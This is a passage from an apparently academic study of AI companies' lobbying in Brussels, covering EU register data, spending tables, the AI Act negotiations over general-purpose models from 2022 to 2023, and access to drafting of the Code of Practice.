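Companies probably do send far more requests. In spring 2026 companies and trade associations were 47% of the organisations in the Register and NGOs were 27%, according to Kergueno. Companies also have more lobbyists, and because the AI Act's duties fall on them, each has a reason to ask about its own products. Officials who need to know how a model works also have to ask the people who built it, as Bouwen's theory of access would predict. A few organisations can also account for a large part of the total. The 500 most active, about 3% of the Register,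 held 47% of all Commission meetings between December 2024 and April 2026.

These reasons do not explain everything. Cabinet members gave NGOs 22% of their meetings during von der Leyen's first term and only 16% in 2025, according to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026), which cites Table.Media's analysis of all policy areas, *Lobby contacts* (2026). Individual companies had 40% in 2025 and trade associations 29%. *Lobby contacts* links the fall in NGOs' share to the Commission's new focus on competitiveness. NGOs' interest in EU policy is unlikely to have fallen by a quarter in that time, so officials' choices about whom to see, or NGOs' expectations of being heard, probably played a part.

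According to Brussels Signal's *NGOs gained influence under von der Leyen while companies lost theirs* (2025), the Commission held 2,747 meetings with NGOs between 2019 and 2024, about 200 more than under the previous president, while meetings with business fell sharply and total contacts fell by 19%. Industry's high share of the AI meetings in 2023 therefore came at a time when business was meeting the Commission less often overall.

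### Meetings from late 2024 to 2026

The Commission's new disclosure rules make it hard to track meeting counts over the drafting of the Code, which ran from autumn 2024 to July 2025. Kergueno found 5,813 meetings in the first four months of the new Commission, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one. Most of the increase comes from about 1,100 additional officials who now have to publish their meetings.

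The Commission also stopped sorting its meetings by topic in 2024, so researchers now have to search the subject lines. Kergueno found 492 meetings on digital issues in those four months, including the AI Act and the enforcement of the Digital Services Act. That is 8% of the total, whereas Transparency International EU had attributed 18% of meetings since 2014 to the two digital portfolios. Lobbyists are unlikely to have lost interest in digital policy in 2025, so the search probably missed meetings whose subject lines use none of the expected words.

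Counts limited to cabinet members avoid the first problem, because cabinets also had to publish their meetings under the old rules. LobbyControl, citing Table.Media's analysis, reports that cabinets had more meetings with companies in 2025 than in any other year since records began in 2014. This is better evidence of a real increase than the totals for the whole Commission, although it covers every industry, not just AI.

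There is one count of big technology companies' meetings for the last months of the drafting. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, which summarises an October 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that the companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025. The AI rules and the Code were often on the agenda, and MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports from the same study that AI was the topic they lobbied on most. The press quoted two rates from the study, three meetings a day and more than one a day. Both are right if "day" means working day, since the half-year had about 125 working days and the companies therefore averaged roughly three meetings a day in all and slightly more than one with the Commission.

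*5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) uses data from MEP Analytics, a Brussels firm, to count American technology companies' meetings with MEPs up to spring 2026. Leading companies averaged 37.1 meetings a month between July 2024 and Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, and 44.5 a month after that. Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together held 458 meetings with 206 MEPs in the second period. The same disclosure rules applied throughout, which makes this series more consistent than the Commission's. However, the first period is short and began with a summer break and a newly elected Parliament whose committees had few laws to work on, so part of the 20% rise is probably the Parliament returning to normal activity.

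Unlike the 2023 data, these later counts do not separate each company's lobbying on the AI Act or the Code from its lobbying on other digital laws. Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario's figures, for example, include meetings about the Digital Markets Act, which the same five firms have opposed.

### What the digital industry declares

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have three times added up the lobbying budgets that the digital industry declares in the Register. The total was €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Stieffatre, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the first rise mostly to the largest companies. The 2025 study's figures show that the second was more widely spread.

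| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared spending, whole digital industry | €113 million | €151 million | +34% |
| Declared spending, ten biggest spenders | €40 million | €49 million | +23% |
| Full-time lobbyists | 699 | 890 | +27% |
| Spending per full-time lobbyist | about €162,000 | about €170,000 | +5% |

*Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) gives the spending figures for the ten biggest companies, and The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* gives the number of lobbyists. The last row of the table divides the first row by the third to give spending per lobbyist. This hardly changed, which suggests that most of the extra money went on more lobbyists.

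The ten biggest spenders, which include the trade association Digital Europe, account for only €9 million of the €38 million increase. The 2025 total covers 733 registered groups, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025). Some of them may be new to the Register without being new to lobbying. Kergueno counted 4,112 new registrants from all sectors in 2025, compared with hundreds in a normal year, and attributed the surge largely to the new access rules. A company that had lobbied for years without registering, then registered in 2025 to keep its meetings, would add its whole budget to the total. This does not affect the increases at large companies, which had registered long before.

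Spending totals depend just as much on which organisations are counted. LobbyControl's 2026 league table puts the technology sector's spending at €73 million, less than half the 2025 figure, because it counts only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare €1 million or more. By this count, the sector's spending rose by 58% between 2020 and 2026 and exceeded that of finance (€66.75 million), energy (€52 million) and chemicals and agribusiness (€46.5 million).

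LobbyControl uses the lowest figure in each spending band that a company declares, so its totals tend to be low. It leaves out consultancies and law firms to avoid counting the same money twice. It also removed 16 of 189 entries because the declared sums looked implausible. The organisations behind those entries were little known, had no Brussels office and had few or no meetings with senior Commission officials.

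Such errors are common. After the first league table, in 2025, the two groups complained to the Register's secretariat about entries they suspected were wrong, and the secretariat's inquiry led to changes worth €47.7 million across all sectors. Nine lobbies had declared too little and together added €2.45 million. The other €45.3 million came from lowering or deleting entries that had been too high, although the groups' main worry is that companies hide spending. Most of the mistakes seem to come from obscure registrants, so they affect totals like the €151 million more than what is known about Google or Meta.

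### What individual model providers declare

The following budgets for four large companies that develop AI models are worked back from the increases that LobbyControl reports. Each figure is the lower end of a range.

| Company | Declared in 2020 | Declared in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | €4.25 million | €10 million or more |
| Amazon | €1.75 million | €9 million |
| Apple | €2 million | €8 million |
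| Microsoft | €5 million | €7 million |

Google's lobbying budget rose by €1 million between 2025 and 2026, and Amazon's rose by €2 million, the largest increase of any technology company. Meta's budget is now in the Register's top band, so further increases no longer show there.

Less public information is available on companies whose main business is AI models. Stieffatre names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as recent arrivals in Brussels that are adding to the industry's spending, but gives no budgets for them. They are much newer to the city than Google or Microsoft, so a small budget in an early year would not mean that a company had little influence. In its first summer, when it had at most 22 employees, Mistral got a meeting with the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act.

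Other countries' registers help a little. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary declared spending between €180,001 and €190,000 on lobbying the German parliament and government in 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The German bands at that level are €10,000 wide, a tenth the width of the EU's.

In the United States, companies report their lobbying spending every quarter. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) shows that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, and that both figures were public three weeks after the quarter ended. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, which brought its 2026 spending above its total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). These sums don't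 measure lobbying in Brussels, where the companies' priorities and staff are different. But they let an outsider see that a company increased its lobbying in the spring of a given year, which the EU's yearly bands do not.

Chinese model providers barely appear in these counts. In 2021 Corporate Europe Observatory found that fewer than 1% of the companies lobbying on digital policy had head offices in China or Hong Kong, and by 2026 only six registered organisations gave China as their base. Some Chinese companies register through a European subsidiary, as the carmaker BYD does in the Netherlands, so the true number is higher.

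### What the numbers leave out

A company's declared lobbying budget covers more than AI. Microsoft's €7 million, for example, also pays for its work on permits for data centres, which it described to the Commission as a "strategic priority". If its budget rises in a year when the AI Act is being amended, the reason could be the Act, the permits or a dispute over cloud computing.

Meeting lists are more relevant but can still mislead. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI met the office of Teresa Ribera, the Commissioner in charge of competition. A count of AI providers' meetings during the dispute over the AI rules would include this one. The meeting notes, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025), show that OpenAI complained about Google, Microsoft and Apple and asked the Commission to stop large platforms locking in their customers. Counting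 all these companies' meetings together as "Big Tech" or "industry" lobbying would hide this disagreement.

Some meetings that look like lobbying are closer to supervision. In 2026 the Commission held "four or five" meetings with Anthropic, a spokesman said, according to the news site PYMNTS. They discussed whether the EU could get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised fears of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so the Commission had its own reasons to meet. A rise in a provider's meetings after the AI Office began overseeing the largest models could therefore mean more lobbying or closer supervision.

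Outsiders usually know only the title of an MEP's meeting because, as Corporate Europe Observatory points out, people can request documents about meetings from the Commission but not from individual MEPs. Most of what is known about the talks in 2023 comes from MEPs who chose to describe them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that OpenAI showed her what ChatGPT could do, assured her that the company was working hard on safety and asked for "flexibility".

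Counts of Commission and Parliament meetings leave out lobbying of national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the German model developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. None of these meetings would be counted, although Germany's position carried great weight in the Council.

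Large companies also fund other organisations that argue on their side. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, names several funded by the big technology firms, including the start-up association Allied for Startups and the think tank Center for Data Innovation. The Center claimed that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. Allied for Startups denies that its sponsors shape its positions, and the Center's parent organisation denies that funding determines its conclusions. Whether or not funding influences them, these organisations' meetings appear under their own names, so a tally of Google's or Amazon's meetings does not include them.

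Even a complete list of meetings would show which companies had access but not what they gained from it. The burst of meetings in March 2023 has more than one possible explanation. By June the Parliament had dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk and had put lighter duties on foundation models, the negotiators' term at the time for models that can power many different products. Corporate Europe Observatory reads this as a success for the lobbyists. But Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, had already objected that the March proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk, and MEPs like him might have voted the same way without any meetings. The proposal also gave companies a reason to ask for meetings, which would produce the same peak whether or not they changed anyone's mind. Separating these explanations requires comparing the papers that companies sent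 with the successive drafts of the law.

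## Lobbying over general-purpose models in the AI Act, 2022 to 2023

Governments have since released papers and minutes that allow this comparison for two campaigns. From mid-2022 to June 2023, American developers tried to keep general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In the autumn of 2023, the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha opposed binding duties on the models themselves, and their home governments adopted their argument.

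### What OpenAI asked for

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, but a general-purpose system has no single intended use. Two drafts from 2022 were meant to address this. On 20 April a draft report in the Parliament proposed treating as high-risk any system that could write text people would wrongly take for human work. On 15 June France, then chairing the Council, proposed applying the Act to general-purpose systems unless the provider ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions. A provider would lose this exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to think people might misuse the system.

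Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels the same month. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the EU would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), the TIME report based on document requests, quotes an official who complained that the company did not explain what good regulation would look like.

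OpenAI did so in September, in the seven-page paper it sent to Commission and Council officials. Besides arguing that its systems were not high-risk in themselves, OpenAI asked for four changes:

- An exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses, regularly assess how people might misuse their systems and take reasonable steps to prevent it. This would replace the French clause on misuse.
- No high-risk listing for systems that produce human-like text or realistic images. OpenAI thought the Act's rules on labelling AI content were enough.
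- Freedom to update a system for safety reasons without a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. If the provider later found that an update did harm, it would have to undo it.
- Narrower high-risk categories in education and employment. They would cover AI that decides whom to hire or admit, but not AI that drafts job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit.

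OpenAI had a good argument for the first change. Under the French clause, a provider that studied misuse would lose the exemption because of what it learned, so not studying misuse would be safer. But OpenAI's suggested wording did not provide for outside checks on the company's assessments. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the wording amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

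An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had sent the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft. The spokesperson added that the Act had since changed a good deal and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI. If officials did ask for the paper, part of it may not count as lobbying under the Transparency Register's rules, which exclude answers to specific requests for expertise. Replacement wording for the law seems unlikely to fall under that exclusion, though.

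OpenAI met the Commission again on 31 March 2023 and demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. It told officials it could adjust the model to refuse, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. As Perrigo points out, researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals with the right prompts.

### Google, Microsoft and their allies

Google met the Commission on 28 June 2022, before OpenAI sent its paper. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (王, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, summarises the minutes. Google was willing to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on its models. It objected to rules that put most of the burden on developers, and it wanted exemptions for open-source and research models. In a paper three weeks later, Google said that general-purpose developers would find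 some duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and data governance, difficult or impossible to meet.

Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, wanted the AI Act to regulate products instead of models. In March 2023 it told the Commission that the rules should depend on how risky each use of AI is, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Under such rules, a company that used a model to screen job applicants would have duties, and the model's developer would have few or none. Microsoft was also one of 23 companies and research bodies that signed a letter in November 2022 asking the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, to delete the separate chapter on general-purpose AI.

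The US government sided with the companies. In October 2022 it sent the EU a non-paper, an unofficial statement of its position, which said risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). European trade associations, including the employers' federation BusinessEurope, made similar objections that autumn. If Klüver is right that a coalition's combined resources matter for influence, OpenAI's own paper may have added little.

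### What the drafts then contained

In late September 2022 the Czech government proposed a text that no longer applied the high-risk duties directly to general-purpose systems. Instead, the Commission would work out the details within 18 months of the law taking effect. The Council adopted this approach as its negotiating position in December. The companies had gained a delay and another chance to lobby, but general-purpose systems stayed within the Act.

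Lobbying may explain part of this change, since Google had objected in June and July, and trade associations and OpenAI wrote in September. The American non-paper responded to the Czech text, so it cannot have caused the change, though it may have helped keep it in place. National governments also had their own reason for the change. According to the Czech text, the delay would let them take full part in deciding how the duties applied.

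The Parliament changed course twice. In December 2022 its lead MEPs set general-purpose systems aside to deal with separately, but by March 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, they were proposing to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. OpenAI's paper had not settled the matter. By June the Parliament had dropped the high-risk label, and its position contained separate duties for foundation models.

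| What OpenAI wanted | Parliament's text of June 2023 | What else could explain a match |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems not high-risk by default | Matched, but with new duties for foundation models | Google, Microsoft, trade associations and the US government wanted the same, and some MEPs already opposed the label |
| Exemption for providers that manage misuse | Not matched, as the text had no exemption of this kind | |
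| No high-risk listing for human-like text | Matched | The Act's labelling rules covered much of the same ground |
| Safety updates without a new assessment | Perrigo reports no matching change | |
| Narrower categories in education and employment | Partly matched by an exemption for AI that only assists human decisions | Other companies, including Uber, also objected to the broad categories |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups, read the paper for TIME and concluded, "They got what they asked for." She was right about the clause on human-like text, but the Parliament had also added duties that OpenAI had not asked for, on risk assessment, data quality, documentation and copyrighted training material, and had deleted the exemption that OpenAI had tried to improve. 王 counts 16 provisions on foundation models in the June text, against three on other general-purpose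 AI, and takes this as evidence that American lobbying had failed.

The disagreement comes from comparing the June text with different earlier texts. It was clearly easier on OpenAI than the March 2023 proposal, but stricter than the Council's position of December 2022. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the late introduction of the foundation-model category, so it probably did not see the result as a defeat.

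A public threat seems to have had less effect than the private papers. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but took this back within days. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, replied that the EU's AI rules were not negotiable, and van Sparrentak said that MEPs should not let American companies blackmail them. The Parliament voted for the duties on foundation models three weeks later.

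Google's position of June 2022 came close to the final law. Providers must now write technical documentation and inform the companies that build on their models, the two duties Google had said it would accept. Most open-source models are exempt from both, as Google had wanted. Google may have steered negotiators towards these duties, or it may equally have named the minimum that any workable law would contain, because companies that build products on a model cannot meet their own duties without knowing what the model does.

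### American companies during the trilogue

After the trilogue began in June 2023, most American companies no longer questioned whether the EU should regulate general-purpose models, but argued about how. The Swedish government released several of their papers to Corporate Europe Observatory after a document request. In September, Google wrote that the rules should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's, but asked negotiators to exempt models that are not on the market and to remove references to independent experts.

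Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set out the three EU institutions' versions of the law side by side. A fourth column gave Meta's reasons and its proposed wording, which negotiators could have copied directly. Few civil society groups have the staff to produce anything similar.

On 13 October Microsoft updated its position, recommending that the Act focus on the most capable category of models and suggesting computing power as the dividing line. Four days later the press reported that negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable" foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside information. That seems likely, since officials in 27 governments followed the talks, but Google had made a related suggestion in September, so the idea may already have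 been circulating.

A few days after Microsoft's paper, Google took a different position and asked negotiators to reject the top tier. It compared the plan to checking how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. The final law has a top tier defined by computing power, which is closer to Microsoft's position.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral was only a few months old when the trilogue started, but it had raised €105 million, and one of its founding advisers was Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. As minister, he had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules from those in the United States. In June 2023 he helped start an open letter in which more than 150 European companies warned that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness.

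France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues after he left office, and French senators criticised what they saw as a conflict of interest, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. O and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, also sat on the French prime minister's advisory committee on generative AI, with people from Google and Meta.

The most direct testimony of influence comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of another French company, the AI start-up Dust. After President Emmanuel Macron invited Dust and Mistral to dinner at the Élysée Palace, Polu wrote on Twitter that he had said something one week and seen the top of the French state make an announcement based on it the next. But he posted this on 15 June 2023, five months before France's paper with Germany and Italy, so he must have meant an earlier announcement.

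In Germany, Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said before June 2023 that the company did not lobby. Twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries followed, and in August he also attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, where he met the entire government. Papers that LobbyControl obtained show that the company's main request was for the EU to regulate the uses of AI models, not the models themselves. In October the economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly" rules that would include general-purpose AI.

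Habeck's position resembled Aleph Alpha's, but American companies had been making the same argument for over a year. His ministry also had its own interest in AI before the meetings began. An internal memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" on the subject because of the wide media coverage.

The Commission also worried about depending on foreign technology. According to a briefing for its meeting with Mistral in the summer of 2023, 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China, which limited the EU's control. Officials who already wanted a European supplier were probably easy to persuade that strict rules might cause one to fail, which would fit Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbyists and their allies.

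### The three governments' paper and the December deal

At a Council working group on 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of the talks over the issue, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. On 19 November the three governments proposed in a joint paper that developers instead follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are short standard descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it.

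France seemed to have reversed its position, since the strict draft of June 2022 had come from a French chair of the Council. The reversal fits the view that France changed its mind once a French company stood to lose from strict rules. But the chair is supposed to find a compromise among all 27 member states, so the draft may never have reflected what France itself wanted.

The three governments had a strong bargaining position because their countries have nearly half of the EU's population and, under the Council's voting rules, they needed only one more government to block the law. Time was also short. Spain's presidency of the Council ended in December, and Belgium would have had only a few weeks to finish before the Parliament turned to the 2024 elections. A small group of governments could therefore demand concessions without convincing anyone that it was right.

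The Commission offered a compromise on 20 November. It kept binding duties but replaced some of the Parliament's demands with model cards, and reserved the heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The idea of using model cards may have come from the three governments' paper, although many developers already published them. The threshold probably came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which had used the same number three weeks earlier.

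Negotiators reached the final deal on 9 December after about 36 hours of talks. It included the Act's two tiers of duty, a basic one for all providers and a heavier one for those whose models carry systemic risk. The deal lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, which brings more models under the heavier duties, although 王 calls this a further concession to industry.

| Request | Who made it | The December 2023 deal |
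|---|---|---|
| No binding duties on models | Aleph Alpha, Mistral, the three governments | Refused |
| Codes of conduct in place of law | The three governments | Partly met, because providers can use a code to show that they comply with binding duties |
| Heavier duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft, Mistral | Met |
| Exemption for open-source models | Mistral, Google, trade associations | Mostly met, except for models with systemic risk |
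| No disclosure about training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral | Refused, as every provider must publish a summary |
| No compulsory checks by independent experts | Microsoft | Mostly met |

The American government had also made the last of Microsoft's requests, arguing in August 2023 that the experts who check foundation models need not be fully independent.

The start-ups' main demand failed, but both were content with the result. Mensch told Le Monde that the Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral, and Andrulis said that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". Their satisfaction is understandable, because GPT-4 was then the only model above the threshold, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. An earlier estimate had put about ten providers in the top tier discussed in October. The relief was partly temporary, since a fixed threshold covers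 more models as developers use more computing power.

### Did the start-ups succeed where American companies had failed?

In a thesis, 王 tried to explain why two small companies apparently achieved more than Google or Microsoft. 王 compared four versions of the law, from June 2022 to December 2023, with lobbying records and tested three possible explanations.

One claim is that the European start-ups had access to governments that their American rivals lacked. 王 accepts this, citing Macron's dinner, Aleph Alpha's meetings and the scarcity of records of American companies lobbying national governments on the Act. But governments don't have to publish most such contacts, so the scarcity of records is weak evidence that little lobbying took place. Papers released by Sweden show that Google, Microsoft and Meta did lobby national governments, and Altman toured European capitals in 2023. The start-ups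 may well have had warmer relations with Macron and German Chancellor Olaf Scholz, but they were not the only companies with access to national governments.

王 rejects the idea that the start-ups had a better message. Both groups of companies argued that strict rules would harm Europe's competitiveness, and both combined private meetings with statements to the press. They also made similar threats. Altman talked of leaving Europe, and O said that the Act could kill Mistral.

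The remaining explanation is that officials trusted the start-ups more. Mistral and Aleph Alpha offered less technical detail than the American companies, so the need for expertise, which is central to Bouwen's theory of access, cannot alone explain why ministers listened. 王 suggests that the two companies seemed more credible because they competed with American firms and stood for European independence in technology, but concedes in the thesis that the evidence is indirect and many documents are missing. Interviews with the officials would be a better test.

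The voting weight of France and Germany may be a simpler explanation. A government worried about a national company can threaten to block a law in the Council, whereas the US government can only send papers. Mistral and Aleph Alpha only needed to persuade two governments that already wanted European AI companies to succeed, so they did not have to be more persuasive than Google in general.

The difference between winners and losers is also smaller than it looks. American companies had already got rid of the high-risk label by June 2023, and in December they gained the narrow top tier and were mostly exempt from outside audits. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, many people involved in the talks noticed that Microsoft, Google and others lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

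In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory presents no document showing that the two companies coordinated, and they didn't need to, since they wanted many of the same changes.

### What national negotiators saw

National officials who negotiated in the Council rarely discuss their contacts with companies in public. For *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, a master's dissertation at the Lisbon university ISCTE, Padeiro (2024) interviewed seven of these officials anonymously between May and July 2024. Three came from southern Europe, two from western Europe and one each from the north and the east. The questions concerned Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Mistral.

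All seven described lobbying as a normal part of work in Brussels and position papers as one of its main tools. Several found the papers helpful because they explained technical points that national officials could not easily work out alone. Two said the papers were often lobbying "disguised as information" but contained some useful proposals, for example on identifying people by their faces or other physical traits. Two others complained that the number of papers caused confusion and slowed decisions.

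Four of the negotiators said that companies had first approached many governments and then concentrated on those whose positions matched their own. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts this pattern, which makes influence harder to detect because the governments' positions would match the companies' requests whether or not the lobbying had any effect.

Padeiro's dissertation cannot show whether lobbying changed the law, because it assumes from the start that lobbying did. Its sample is also small, and the people in it were chosen because they had dealt with the five companies. The dissertation is better evidence of how the companies lobbied, and it confirms that large American firms had direct contact with national negotiators during the talks.

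### Which contacts the registers recorded

The public lists of meetings recorded only a small part of the two campaigns.

| Contact | Entry in an EU register or meeting list | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google with Commission officials, June 2022 | Required only if one of the Commission's most senior people attended | Minutes released on request |
| OpenAI's paper, September 2022 | None required | TIME's document request |
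| US government's non-paper, October 2022 | None required | Open Future's report |
| OpenAI's seven meetings with MEPs, 2023 | Yes, without minutes | Parliament's lists |
| Mistral's three meetings with MEPs, October 2023 | Yes, without minutes | Parliament's lists |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta's papers to governments, 2023 | None required | Document request in Sweden |
| Mistral and Dust's dinner with Macron, 2023 | None required | A guest's post on Twitter |
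| Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings in Germany, 2023 | None required | LobbyControl's research |

The contacts that probably mattered most in autumn 2023 took place in Paris and Berlin. Judging influence by the Parliament's lists that year would have put Google and Microsoft far ahead of Mistral, with Aleph Alpha hardly noticeable.

The dates on released documents can also mislead. A copy of OpenAI's 2022 paper carries a Commission reference dated 11 May 2023, which probably reflects when officials processed it for release. 王 dates the paper to May 2023 and treats it as part of that spring's lobbying. But the paper describes drafts from the summer of 2022 as current, and Perrigo confirms that OpenAI sent it in September 2022. The date matters for judging OpenAI's influence, because a paper from May 2023 could not have affected the Council's position of December 2022.

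Some records may also have been released too late to inform the debate. The minutes of Google's June 2022 meeting carry a reference dated September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. If the Commission released them only then, MEPs could not have used them when they voted on the law.

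## Who could take part in drafting the Code of Practice

Once the AI Act was settled, companies that had lobbied over it had to persuade the people drafting the Code of Practice. The AI Office made this easier than during the trilogue, when outsiders depended on leaks and friendly officials. It published three drafts and took comments from about 1,000 participants. Model providers could use the same channels as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the drafters.

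### How participants got in

The AI Office invited applications on 30 July 2024 and closed them on 25 August. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for different groups:

- Model providers had to operate in the EU or show that they had taken real steps towards doing so.
- Other companies and trade associations had to show the same, and also that the Code would affect them or their members.
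- Civil society groups and rights holders' organisations needed a presence in the EU and had to represent a wider group of people with a stake in the Code.
- Academics and other independent experts had to show expertise in at least one of the Code's topics. They could live anywhere, and they took part as individuals.

The drafting process required every organisation to be listed in the Transparency Register, unlike the Commission's open consultations. But experts who joined as individuals did not have to register, and the AI Office asked only applicants for chair positions to declare their interests. An academic with research funding from a provider could probably join without disclosing it.

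The condition on representing others also had uneven effects. The AI Office encouraged single organisations and individual rights holders to work through an association, so a novelist or small publisher had to rely on one. Google could take part both under its own name and through its trade associations.

While applications were open, the AI Office also ran a written consultation on what the Code should contain. It received almost 430 submissions.

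### The chairs and their working groups

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and participants did not vote on it. The AI Office chose these unpaid experts from the applicants and barred anyone with a financial or other interest that could affect their independence.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
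| Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Providers' internal risk management | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Bengio is a pioneer of modern AI, Peukert is a professor of copyright law and Schaake is a former MEP. According to the biographies in the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online* (2024), none of the thirteen worked for a model provider at the time, though Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

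The chairs had a good deal of discretion. The AI Office wanted the final text to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while still putting the law into practice convincingly, but it gave no formula for weighing a comment from OpenAI against one from a writers' association. Participants who could explain an objection to the chairs in person and answer their questions therefore had an advantage over those who could only submit comments in writing.

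### Three drafts in four months

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, held online on 30 September 2024. The chairs published their first draft on 14 November, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. After each draft, the working groups met online to discuss it, the chairs held a workshop with providers, and participants could send written comments. The AI Office had originally planned to allow two weeks for these comments. National governments followed the work through the AI Board, which is made up of their representatives, and a subgroup of the Board met the chairs.

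The schedule left participants little time to read the drafts. The first draft came out on a Thursday and the working groups began to meet the following Monday. They began to meet six days after the third draft came out. Participants had more than three weeks with the second draft, but these included Christmas and New Year. In January, rights holders also had a template to study for the summaries of training data that providers must publish, because the AI Office was taking comments on it until the end of that month.

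The third draft of the Code contained two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission. Participants sent their last comments at the end of March. The chairs then worked on the final version for over three months without publishing another draft. The AI Office had first planned to finish in April, then in May, and the Code appeared on 10 July. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access during those final months.

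### The workshops for providers

The AI Office publicly announced the provider workshops from the start. It described providers as the "main addressees" of the Code and invited them to meet the chairs in every drafting round, in addition to the plenary.

The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs based that draft on the written consultation and this workshop. Providers therefore discussed the Code with the chairs before the working groups met to discuss any text. A first draft tends to settle which questions people argue about later. Four rounds of these workshops had taken place by the end of March 2025.

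| Channel | Model providers | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|
| Written consultation, summer 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Workshop with the chairs before the first draft | Yes | No |
| Plenaries and working groups | Yes | Yes |
| Written comments on each draft | Yes | Yes |
| Workshops with the chairs on the drafts | After every draft | Once, after the third draft |
| Planned chance to tell the closing plenary whether they would use the Code | Yes | No |

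Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 30 April 2025. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as European companies such as Mistral.

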